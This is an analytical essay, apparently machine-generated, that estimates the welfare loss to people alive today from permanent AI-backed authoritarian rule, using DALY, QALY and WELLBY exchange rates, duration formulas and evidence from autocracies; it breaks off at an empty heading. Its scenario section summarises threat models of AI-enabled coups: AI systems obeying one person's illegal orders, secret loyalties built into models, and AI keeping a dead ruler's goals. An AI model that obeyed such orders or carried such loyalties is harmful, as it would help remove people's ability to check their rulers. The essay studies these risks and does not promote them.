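# Pricing permanent AI-backed authoritarian rule in welfare terms for people alive today

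## What is being priced, and in which units

Authoritarian entrenchment is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to secure lasting rule by people whom the governed can neither remove nor check. Rulers have so far depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. AI systems that did this work could free a government or small group from that dependence and let it hold power indefinitely without killing many people. Pricing this outcome means stating how much worse off it would leave people, in a unit that can also measure the harm from deaths and illnesses. Someone with a limited budget could then compare efforts to prevent it with, say, buying malaria nets.

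Death counts are a poor measure of the harm from permanent authoritarian rule. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on averting disasters even if only the present generation matters, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. A nearly bloodless seizure of every government on Earth falls outside that definition, and a death count would include only the people who died in the takeover or in prison afterwards. Yet few people would call that future harmless, and many would presumably give up a good deal to avoid it.

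### People alive today

This estimate counts only people alive today, although permanent rule would also affect generations not yet born. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also covers everyone who might come to exist. The count includes today's infants, for the whole of their lives, and people who already live under autocracies that might otherwise have fallen. It excludes a child born ten years from now and any loss to civilisation's long-run prospects.

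Counting only people alive today also limits how many years count. Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the remainder to 40 years. A regime that lasts a thousand years would then harm the average living person no more than one that lasts their remaining 40. The limit would rise if AI also lengthened lives, and Bostrom considers a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years in the same paper. His model multiplies years of life by a quality weight, which has one value before advanced AI and another after it. A lower second value could represent a bad government, but the weights are inputs to the model, and the hard part is finding a defensible one.

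### Units built on health

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. A death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived. An illness counts as the number of years spent ill, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living 40 years with a condition weighted 0.1 counts as 4.

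Disability weights come from surveys. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, ran the standard procedure in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different conditions and picked the healthier one. A regression converted these choices, across 255 health states, into positions on a line, placing two states further apart the more respondents agreed on which was healthier. Because these positions don't show how the states compare with death, the survey also asked people to choose between a health programme that had saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness and one that had spared a larger number a lifelong, non-fatal condition. These answers were noisy. Raising the larger number from 1,500 to 10,000 shifted the share who chose that programme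 by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education, so the team instead fitted its results to an earlier set of global weights. The final weights run from 0.004, for anaemia and for mildly impaired distance vision, to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis.

That procedure cannot measure political freedom, and its designers did not intend it to. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that since 2010 the weights have reflected only how healthy a state is, and not quality of life, social undesirability or stigma. A healthy person therefore has a weight of zero whether in a prison cell or at home. The latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers diseases, injuries and risk factors, so autocracy could add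 to its totals only by making people ill, injuring them or killing them. An analyst can still invent a weight for subjection and use it in the DALY formula, but the result will rest on evidence from somewhere other than health surveys.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life weighted by its quality, with full health at 1 and death at 0, so ten years at 0.8 make 8 QALYs. The weights express preferences. If a respondent finds ten years in some state as good as eight healthy years, that state gets a weight of 0.8. States worse than death can have negative weights. Turner and colleagues consider the QALY broader than the DALY because it can reflect effects on daily living. However, the widely used EQ-5D questionnaire covers only mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. It would register a dissident's fear as anxiety, but someone content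 under authoritarian rule would show no loss from it.

The conventional QALY also assumes that the value of a year in a given condition does not depend on how long the condition lasts. Multiplying a yearly loss by 40 relies on this assumption. People might mind a year of subjection more when they know the subjection will never end, or they might get used to it, and either would make the total wrong.

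### Units built on satisfaction and income

A wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Researchers use surveys to estimate how people's life satisfaction varies with unemployment, loneliness or noise. If entrenchment lowered satisfaction by 0.5 points for a million people for ten years (illustrative figures), the loss would be 5 million WELLBYs. The unit can capture the effects of politics, as long as people feel them and report them. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written for British officials who assess public spending, lists the ability to influence decisions among the factors linked with wellbeing.

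Equivalent income is the change in income that a person would regard as equal to a given gain or loss. Calculating it requires an assumption about how wellbeing depends on income, usually logarithmic utility, in which wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of income. Doubling any income M then adds the same amount of wellbeing, ln(2M) − ln(M) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a doubling can serve as a unit. For example, a rise from $500 to $1,000 a year is worth as much as a rise from $50,000 to $100,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the main British manual for such appraisals, assumes that the value of extra money falls somewhat faster as income rises. Under its formula, an extra pound is worth about 2.5 times as much to someone on half the median income as to someone on the median, compared with twice as much under logarithmic utility.

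Now suppose that satisfaction rises by b points for each unit of log income, and that a person with income M stands to lose d points for a year. Two sums of money both have a claim to be the equivalent:

Most the person would pay to avoid the loss = M × [1 − exp(−d/b)]

Least the person would accept to put up with it = M × [exp(d/b) − 1]

With HM Treasury's values of 1.96 for b and £30,673 for average earnings, a one-point loss is priced at about £12,300 by the payment formula and £20,400 by the compensation formula. For a two-point loss, the figures are £19,600 and £54,400. The payment can never exceed a person's income, while the compensation has no limit. The guidance generally recommends compensation, on the grounds that people have a right to the situation they start from. That seems apt for political rights, but the choice of formula can more than double the price of a large loss.

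### Exchange rates

In July 2021, HM Treasury set its rate at £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The low end is the government's value for a QALY, £70,158, divided by seven, which gives £10,023. Seven is the difference between the life satisfaction reported by people without health problems, about 8, and the level the guidance treats as equivalent to death, 1. The high end is average earnings divided by 1.96, which gives £15,649. The central rate is the midpoint. It still stands. When a member of parliament asked about an update in June 2026, the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 guidance and the new Green Book, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). A London School of Economics briefing on the work of Parkes gives the rate as £15,920 in 2024 prices.

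The QALY has more than one price, even within one government. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) contrasts the £70,000 that the health department uses in appraisal with the £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the health service, used in general assessments. NICE raised its threshold to £25,000–£35,000 from April 2026.

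Charitable funders measure benefits in income doublings. GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator, bases its weights on surveys from 2019 and 2020 and on earlier staff judgements. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3. Preventing a death counts as 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. In GiveWell's simplified example, curing 100 children of clubfoot (disability weight 0.237) for 50 years is worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units, roughly as much as preventing the deaths of 20 five-year-olds.

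Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts the grantmaker's weight on health, relative to income, 25% above GiveWell's. That agrees with a rate the grantmaker adopted under its former name, Open Philanthropy, of two natural log units of income, or $100,000, per DALY. Two log units are about 2.9 doublings of income, which is also what GiveWell's 2.3 doublings per DALY comes to when raised by 25%. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) valued two of GiveWell's inputs, a year of doubled consumption and the death of a child under five, in WELLBYs. It dates from August 2020, and its method is now more useful than its rate.

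The rates differ when expressed in a single unit. The last column below treats a DALY averted as equal to a QALY gained. For the British figures, it divides seven WELLBYs by the gain in life satisfaction from doubling income.

| Source | Basis | One healthy year, in income doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, July 2025 | Surveys and judgement | 2.3 |
| Coefficient Giving, December 2025 | 25% more weight on health | 2.9 |
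| HM Treasury, July 2021 | Income coefficient of 1.96 | 5.2 |
| Same, with a lower income coefficient | Income coefficient of 0.35 | 29 |

The coefficient of 0.35 comes from HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which counts values of 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust estimates of income's long-run effect on wellbeing. But the paper also shows that at 0.35, one point of satisfaction for one year is worth about £80,000, more than the roughly £70,000 assigned to an entire year of life. It therefore prefers a rate tied to the QALY, mainly for consistency with other government values. That is a sensible reason for a finance ministry, but it leaves open how much money matters to people. Any estimate that converts satisfaction to income and back is subject to this uncertainty, so it is safer to convert felt losses directly into healthy years at seven to one.

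The charitable rates are uncertain too. GiveWell's are based partly on a 2019 survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* reports that about 38% of respondents chose averting child deaths over any gain in consumption the survey offered, up to $10 million, and the weights depend heavily on how those answers are handled. In *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, GiveWell says it is dissatisfied with the whole approach and names autonomy as something a donor might value that the weights omit. This omission is probably minor for bed nets, but loss of autonomy could be most of the harm from entrenchment.

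Log utility also has no upper limit. If AI made everyone eight times richer, these weights would give each person three units a year, one for each doubling. That is more than the 2.3 units for a whole healthy year, so a tyranny that delivered such growth would appear to leave people better off. The comparison is fair only if a free society with the same technology would have stayed poor, because any growth that would have happened anyway cancels out.

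### The neutral point

DALY and QALY scales include a value for death, but the life-satisfaction scale does not, since its 0 is the worst answer a living respondent can give. Comparing a fall in satisfaction with a death therefore requires a neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than being dead. A year of life at satisfaction s is then worth s minus the neutral point.

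For a person with a life satisfaction of 6 and 40 years left to live (illustrative figures), death means a loss of 240 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 200 if it is 1 and 160 if it is 2. A one-point fall in satisfaction for the rest of their life means a loss of 40 in every case, which is a sixth, a fifth or a quarter of the loss from death. A higher neutral point therefore makes entrenchment look worse relative to killing.

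There is little evidence on where the neutral point lies. HM Treasury cites a small British survey that put it at around 2, but assumes 1, partly because far more people report a satisfaction of 2 or lower than take their own lives. That inference is shaky, since people may stay alive out of hope, fear or duty to others. If a regime were cruel enough to push satisfaction below the neutral point, living under it would count as worse than death.

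### The master formula

The expected loss is a product of four numbers:

Expected loss = P × N × T × L

The expected welfare loss is P × N × T × L. P is the probability of entrenchment, and N is the number of people now alive whom it would affect. T is the average number of years each of them would spend under a rule they would otherwise have escaped or avoided, which depends on how long such rule lasts. L is the loss per person per year, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). N × T gives the person-years of lost freedom. With purely illustrative inputs of 1%, 8 billion people, 20 years and 0.1 DALYs a year, 160 billion person-years are at stake and the expected loss is 160 million DALYs, or 4 million deaths at 40 DALYs per death. A tenfold error in any input produces a tenfold error in the expected loss.

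L is itself a sum:

L = death and illness + lost income + felt wellbeing + agency as such

All terms must be in the same unit before they are added. For instance, if one healthy year is worth seven WELLBYs, a loss of 0.7 life-satisfaction points for a year equals 0.1 healthy years. The terms also must not overlap. Sick and poor people report lower life satisfaction, so the third term should include only the loss that health and income don't explain. HM Treasury warns of double counting for this reason, and the 0.46-point drop it cites for unemployment excludes the effect of lost wages.

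Agency is a person's real power to choose and act on their own aims, including a share in decisions that bind them. Much of the harm from losing it will already appear in the first three terms, as fear, poverty or early death. The fourth term covers any remaining loss, if agency has value beyond what people feel. None of the exchange rates above gives a value for that loss.

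## Specifying the scenario and how long it lasts

Three terms of the master formula depend on the kind of takeover: N, the number of people affected; T, the years each of them spends under the regime; and L, the yearly loss. N and T are smaller for a coup in one country that collapses after a decade than for a world government that never falls. L varies because a rich and orderly dictatorship does less harm in a year than a murderous one.

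### What AI changes for a ruler

Overthrowing a government has usually taken many accomplices, and a plot fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could reduce the number needed. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. A few people at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable models for a while, which would give it something like a huge staff of strategists and hackers. The report bases these scenarios on reasoning about what capable AI would allow, and it gives no success rate.

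A ruler then has to keep power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point to two limits that human police and soldiers place on any government. If a government treats the population its forces come from too badly, those forces may overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated policing weakens both limits and lets the state watch far more people, so the state might break up protest movements before they grow large enough to matter.

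Some evidence from before the current generation of AI suggests that surveillance suppresses protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, for both commercial customers and the state. But the study measured protest, and a government can face fewer protests without being any less likely to fall in the next 50 years.

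Language models extend surveillance from faces to what people write and say. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to draft sales material and fix code for a social-media monitoring tool. The users described the tool as sending Chinese security agencies reports on protests in Western countries. So there is demand for such tools, though this case doesn't show how well they work.

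The largest change would come if rulers stopped needing the population. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on the rise of democracy, argues that elites shared power largely because it served them. They needed mass armies, and soldiers were easier to recruit when they got political rights in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and citizens wanted votes in exchange for paying them. Industry required educated workers. If machines do the fighting and the work, these reasons for sharing power weaken.

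The review puts less weight on fear of armed revolt, since gun ownership and democracy hardly correlate across countries. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but bringing down Muammar Qaddafi still required NATO air power. If the review is right, ordinary people's leverage has come more from their usefulness than from the threat of revolt, and a ruler could escape that leverage without an invincible robot army.

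States that live on oil revenue offer a rough precedent. Kulveit and colleagues note that when a government doesn't depend on taxes from its citizens, they take less part in politics, and it can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, places it among the three most democratic countries in the world. Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, so money that frees a government from depending on its citizens may do more to preserve an autocracy than to create one.

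### Reasons to doubt that it would last

No regime has yet made itself permanent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, names three forces that have brought totalitarian governments down: outside rivals, resistance at home and trouble over succession. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany after 12 years and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia after four. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for over 76 years and is still in power.

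Succession looks like the hardest problem for permanent rule, since even a dictator with complete control of the police will die. 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler could direct an AI system to keep pursuing the same goals afterwards, with digital error correction to prevent the goals from drifting. That would require very advanced technology, but ordinary dictatorships already survive the loss of a leader more often than not. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the group that leaders come from and the rules for choosing them, so one regime can have several leaders. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

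Splits within the elite may be harder for AI to prevent. Automation can replace officers who would refuse to fire on a crowd, but people still have to control the machines, and if several people share control, they can fall out as members of a junta can. In Geddes and colleagues' data, regimes in which officers ruled collectively ended at a rate of about 13% a year, compared with about 2% for monarchies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials would not build power bases of their own, but this holds only if the ruler succeeds in controlling them. Otherwise, they become a new kind of rival to the ruler.

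It also matters which ways out AI would close. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions all depend on force, and an AI-run army would make each of them harder. Geddes and colleagues find that fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. But removing the threat of force could make these peaceful exits rarer too, because insiders often negotiate when they fear something worse, and a ruler with nothing to fear has little reason to hold an election that could be lost. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these figures that AI would mostly block the exits that seldom led to freedom.

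Outside rivals matter most when a regime holds only part of the world. In one path that 80,000 Hours describes, the government of a single large country entrenches itself with technology that it invents, buys or steals. Other states could still outcompete the regime, shelter its exiles or go to war with it. A world government would have no such rivals, so N and T tend to rise together. An analyst who picks them separately may end up with an odd combination, such as a global regime that falls as easily as a national one.

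Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, object to predictions of permanent lock-in. They compare the people who make these predictions with Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee how markets and elected governments would respond. Wages rose, democracies built welfare states, and regulators broke up Standard Oil. No one could have predicted those responses in detail, and Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to find new ones. Their argument is a good reason to lower P, the probability that a democracy falls to entrenched rule. It is a weaker reason to lower T, because a regime that had already abolished elections and courts would have removed the institutions needed to correct it.

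80,000 Hours multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone tries it and a 5% chance that they succeed, which comes to about 0.3%. It calls all three numbers very uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom it cites, puts the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Both estimates concern rule that lasts far longer than a normal human lifespan. A 60-year regime would be too short to count in Caplan's estimate but would still last for the rest of most people's lives, so the probability relevant here should be higher than the probability of rule for millennia.

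### Three scenarios

The rest of the estimate uses three scenarios, which differ in how the rulers treat people. Any of them could last ten years or forever.

**Scenario A** is material abundance without political power. It resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, except that a small group holds control here, whereas in their account humans in general may lose it. Machines produce most of what people need, and the state provides a comfortable income. Crime is low and public services work well. People choose their friends, hobbies and partners. They may still vote, but voting doesn't change who rules or what the rulers do. Residents who dislike a new law can complain to an AI official and get a polite answer. Police systems would detect plans for a large protest before the organisers had set a date.

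**Scenario B** is rule like that of today's closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for a national leader or legislature in multiparty elections. It is the easiest scenario to study because 2.3 billion people, or 28% of the world, lived that way in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues. Most of them spend an ordinary day at work, at school or with their families. They also learn which subjects to avoid online, and they know they would probably lose a dispute with a well-connected official. Journalists, activists and some minorities face much worse, including prison and torture. China, Saudi Arabia and North Korea all rank near the bottom of the institute's democracy index, but conditions in them differ so widely that few people would be indifferent about which to live in. An analyst should therefore say which country scenario B is meant to resemble.

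**Scenario C** is mass terror. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the twentieth century's totalitarian atrocities killed tens of millions of people, perhaps over 100 million. People in scenario C can't trust those around them, and they can lose their home, their family or their life because a neighbour reports a remark, or for no reason.

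AI could make scenario C either more or less likely. Past rulers used terror partly because they could not tell who was plotting against them, and a ruler who can identify the plotters can arrest ten people instead of ten thousand. But a state that doesn't need its people as workers or soldiers loses little by killing them. People in scenario A would also depend on the goodwill of rulers who gain nothing from feeding them, so a regime could begin as A and turn into B or C under a successor. A careful estimate would include a probability for each scenario and allow for such changes.

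### Expected years under the regime

Suppose that the regime has a constant yearly chance h of ending, and that each person has a constant yearly chance m of dying. A person stops living under the regime when either event happens, so the two rates add. The chance of still being alive and under the regime after t years is exp[−(h + m)t]. Summing that chance over all future years gives the expected time:

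T = 1 / (h + m)

Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years for the average living person implies that m is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The values of h below are illustrative.

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Chance that it lasts over 40 years | Expected years per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 13 |
| 2.5% | 37% | 20 |
| 0.5% | 82% | 33 |
| 0 | 100% | 40 |

Permanence therefore at most triples the loss for people alive today, compared with a regime that has a 5% yearly chance of ending. Lowering that chance from 0.5% to zero adds only seven years under the regime, even though a regime with a 0.5% chance would probably end within 140 years. Permanence would matter far more if AI also greatly extended lives, because m would then be close to zero.

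Historical data help to estimate h. The median regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 14 years, which corresponds to about 5% a year at a constant rate. But more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so the relevant event for T is the end of autocracy itself. The median unbroken spell of autocracy lasted 23 years by one dataset's definition of democracy and 28 by another's, or about 3% and 2.5% a year. The loss from permanent autocracy is only twice the loss from an ordinary spell.

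The formula is simple because it ignores age. It assumes a constant death rate, which means that some people die next year and others live past 120. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, a regime with a 5% yearly chance of ending would last for an average of 17 of those years rather than 13, and permanence would multiply the loss by 2.3. Remaining lifespans do vary, but less than the formula implies, so the true figure lies between these two cases.

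When h is uncertain, the correct T is the probability-weighted average of the values of T for each possible h. Suppose an analyst thinks a regime is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 5% yearly chance of ending. Averaging the two values of T gives nearly 27 years, while averaging the two values of h gives 2.5% and a T of 20 years. The second method understates T because the regime will be of one kind or the other, and the permanent kind contributes most of the years.

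Scenario C requires a further adjustment because killing a quarter of the population in four years adds about 7 percentage points to the yearly death rate. Using this higher rate in the formula would cut T under a permanent regime from 40 years to about 10, and so treat the shorter time people spend under the regime as a benefit of the killings. The analyst should keep m at its normal value when calculating T for the survivors' losses, count each killing as a death with all its lost years, and then remove the years the dead would have spent under the regime to avoid counting them twice.

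### People who already live under autocracy

Someone who already lives in an autocracy can also lose from entrenchment, because it removes their chance of release. Suppose that 2% of such people would otherwise become free each year and stay free. This is slightly below the historical rate at which spells of autocracy ended, which seems reasonable because some new democracies fail. Without entrenchment, they can expect to spend about 22 more years under autocracy (1/(0.02 + 0.025)). With permanent entrenchment they can expect 40, so their expected loss is about 18 years of freedom.

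Nord and colleagues find that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. With a world population of 8.2 billion, permanent entrenchment everywhere would cost the following:

| Where people live now | People | Years of freedom lost per person | Person-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies (74%) | 6.1 billion | 18 | 108 billion |
| Democracies (26%) | 2.1 billion | 40 | 85 billion |
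| Total | 8.2 billion | | 193 billion |

More than half of the loss falls on people who are not free today. An estimate would miss this share if it counted only citizens of democracies or assumed that people in autocracies had nothing left to lose. People in autocracies would lose 11 years each at a release rate of 1% a year, and 22 years at 3%. If everyone had exactly 40 years left to live, they would lose about 12 years each at 2%, and the first row would fall to 76 billion.

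The total also assumes that democracies would otherwise last. If some would not, it overstates the harm from AI-backed entrenchment by including freedom that people would have lost anyway. Recent history gives reason to doubt the assumption. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Nord and colleagues count 3.4 billion people, 41% of the world's population, in countries that are becoming more autocratic.

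To allow for this, let r be the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes free and b the yearly chance that a democracy turns into an ordinary autocracy, from which people can again escape at rate r. The expected years of freedom that permanent entrenchment would take away are then:

Person now in a democracy = (r + m) / [m × (b + r + m)]

Person now in an autocracy = r / [m × (b + r + m)]

These give the 40 and 18 years in the table when b is zero. Raising b to 1% lowers them to 33 and 15 years and reduces the total from 193 billion to about 158 billion person-years. The decline since 2016 was roughly 6% a year, and if that continued, the total would be only about 83 billion. But most of that decline comes from the reclassification of India, with its 1.4 billion people, and a single reclassification of that size is a poor guide to the next 40 years. A value of 1% or 2% seems more sensible,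 though nobody can know.

Counting years as either free or unfree hides differences within each group. About 3.7 billion people live in autocracies that still hold multiparty elections, however unfair, and many of them have some room to organise or criticise. A move to scenario B would take that room away at once, but the table counts no loss for the 22 years they would have spent under autocracy anyway. Scenario A might make the same people much richer than they are under their present rulers. L has to include changes like these.

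Most plausible cases are also smaller than permanent rule over the whole world. If entrenchment happened only in a democracy the size of the United States, with 343 million people, the loss would be about 14 billion person-years. In an autocracy of 1.4 billion people, it would be about 25 billion. A later start reduces the loss further because some people alive today will die first. If the regime began in ten years, about 22% of people alive today would have died by then at the assumed death rate, and the average person now in a democracy would lose 31 years of freedom instead of 40.

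## Counting deaths, illness and lost income

Deaths, illness and lost income are the parts of L, the loss per person per year, that researchers already measure. Nobody has observed an AI-backed autocracy, so the figures have to come from ordinary autocracies, and some may not apply to AI-backed ones.

### Regime type and mortality

The most useful evidence on deaths concerns adults. In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) compared 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000, and stayed democratic until at least 2015, with 55 countries that remained autocracies throughout. No single autocracy was a fair match for a new democracy, so they compared each new democracy with a weighted average of the 55, choosing weights that made the average resemble it in income, education, urbanisation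 and child mortality. They estimated democracy's effect as the gap that opened between each new democracy and its average after the transition.

Life expectancy at age 15 was 0.3% higher than in the comparison group after one year and 3% higher after ten. The measure leaves out deaths from HIV, war and natural disasters. HIV is excluded because donors paid for much of its treatment under both kinds of government.

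This result concerns only deaths, so it converts to DALYs without a disability weight. A 15-year-old who would live another 60 years in a democracy (an illustrative figure) would lose 3% of those years by dying 1.8 years early, an average of 0.03 DALYs per person-year. If the same percentage applies at other ages, the average living person, with 40 years left, would lose 1.2 years of life. Allowing ten years for the gap to open lowers the yearly average over those 40 years to 0.027 DALYs.

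The estimate could be too high, because countries where democracy survived may have been doing well for other reasons. It could also be too low, because it leaves out non-fatal illness and because the gap might keep growing after the first decade. It measures what people gain when an autocracy becomes free, which the 6.1 billion people now living in autocracies would miss out on under entrenchment. Applying it to citizens of democracies assumes that the effect works in reverse. Their decline might be slower, because a country that loses its elections still has its hospitals.

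Differences between causes of death make it more plausible that democracy has a real effect on health. Bollyky and colleagues gave each country a running total of its democracy scores since 1900, with older years counting for a little less. This total explained 22% of the variation over time in a country's death rate from cardiovascular disease, compared with 12% for GDP per person. It explained only about 3% for HIV and 4% for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. Controlling blood pressure takes clinics and a reliable supply of drugs for decades, and governments that face voters have more reason to provide them. Foreign donors have concentrated on infectious diseases and child health. With their help, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016 without becoming very democratic.

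Free and fair elections seem to matter most. When the team removed them from its index, the link with deaths from heart disease, tuberculosis and road injuries was no longer statistically significant, though heart disease only narrowly missed the threshold. Removing free expression or any other component made no significant difference.

Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, also found that infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points after democratisation, or 12% of the average rate. An earlier draft, Kudamatsu (2007), put the fall at 1.8 points. The draft compares babies born to the same mother before and after the change, using surveys from 28 countries, so lasting differences between families or countries can't explain the result. With a couple of exceptions, infant mortality did not fall this way where a dictator held and won multiparty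 elections. However, at least four other studies that Bollyky and colleagues cite find no clear link between democracy and infant or child mortality.

These infant deaths add almost nothing to the present estimate, which counts only people alive today, because almost all the infants who would die under a future regime are not yet born. The African evidence still helps test whether democracy improves health at all.

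For scenario B, rule like that of today's closed autocracies, 0.03 is a reasonable starting value. It may be too low if entrenchment covers the whole world, because today's autocracies get some of their medicine from democracies that would no longer exist. In scenario A, where people have abundance but no political power, automated care might be so cheap that a ruler would gain nothing by withholding it, and the loss could be zero. But if AI also produced treatments that made lives much longer, the ruler would decide who received them, and 0.03 could be far too low.

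In scenario C, mass terror, killings account for most of the loss. If a regime kills a quarter of the population once, and each victim would have lived another 40 years, the loss is 10 DALYs for every person alive at the start. That averages 0.25 DALYs per person a year over 40 years, about eight times the figure for scenario B. Bollyky and colleagues' measure would miss most of this loss because it was designed to exclude violent shocks.

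### Mental illness after repression

Hong Kong has unusually good data on mental health from before and during a political crisis. In *Depression and Post-Traumatic Stress During Major Social Unrest in Hong Kong*, Ni, Yao and colleagues assessed a sample of adults nine times from 2009 into the protests of 2019. They counted people as probably depressed if they scored 10 or more on a standard symptom questionnaire, and used a similar cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *The relation of unrest-related distress with probable depression* draws on this study and another team's work to describe a rise in depression from 1.9% a decade earlier to as much as 25% at the height of the protests.

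That huge increase happened during months of street violence. A regime that arrests organisers before they can march might never have such a year. The pandemic followed almost immediately, so later surveys, such as the survey of young people in *Prevalence, time trends, and correlates of major depressive episode* (Wong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), cover both events. Hong Kong therefore shows how a struggle over freedom can harm people's mental health, but the effect of living for decades after the struggle is lost may be different.

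East Germany offers evidence on quieter repression. Its secret police, the Stasi, often followed people, spread rumours about them or got them excluded from university instead of arresting them. Marheinecke, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term psychobiological stress responses following soft political repression*, cite a survey in which about 10% of former East German citizens said they had experienced such treatment. The team recruited 49 people who reported experiencing it at least twice and 51 similar people who reported none. More than 30 years later, the targeted group had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma. The bare basement room used for a stress test reminded several of them of Stasi interrogations, so the researchers had to move the test.

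The sample is small and made up of volunteers, so the size of the difference is hard to generalise. The Stasi also chose its targets, who may have differed from their neighbours before it followed them. Still, the study shows that harm can persist long after a regime has gone.

Neither case gives a DALY figure directly, but they suggest a range. Suppose, for illustration, that a case of depression has an average disability weight of 0.2. If a regime targets 10% of people and a fifth of them become depressed as a result, the loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.004 DALYs per person-year across the whole population. If depression instead stayed 23 percentage points higher across the whole population, as at Hong Kong's peak, the loss would be 0.046, more than the loss from early deaths in scenario B. The low figure seems much more likely for a stable regime, since even Hong Kong's peak was brief.

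### What disability weights leave out

Disability weights cover only health, so a DALY count includes prison, censorship and fear only through the injuries, disorders and early deaths they cause. If a dissident spends ten years in prison and is depressed for two of them, at a weight of 0.2, the sentence adds 0.4 DALYs, and the other eight years add nothing. A journalist who stops reporting out of fear but stays healthy also adds nothing.

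Marheinecke and colleagues' study illustrates the gap. It excluded anyone who had a recent diagnosis of PTSD or a mood disorder such as depression, or who scored above the cut-off for clinical depression in a telephone interview, so a DALY count would have recorded no current loss from these conditions in either group. The people the Stasi had targeted still had more symptoms than the comparison group.

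Even recognised disorders can go uncounted under a dictatorship. *The Suppression of Depression as Multimediation*, a study of psychiatry in Myanmar, argues that doctors in such states diagnosed psychosis far more readily than depression because they could attribute psychosis to biology, whereas depression implied that something was wrong with society. In 2014, a doctor in Yangon surveyed 400 medical staff and found that 20% reported symptoms of depression. When the doctor presented the finding at a psychiatric forum, a government professor became frightened and angry and disputed it.

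Independent surveys can find cases that doctors miss, but only if someone is free to run them. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, Saw, Owens and colleagues (2023), in *Population mental health in Burma after 2021 military coup*, surveyed 7,720 adults online because data were scarce, though their sample was not random. An entrenched regime could make its population look healthier just by preventing such research.

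An analyst who invents a weight for imprisonment or fear to fill these gaps must not count the same harm again under felt wellbeing or agency.

### Democracy and income

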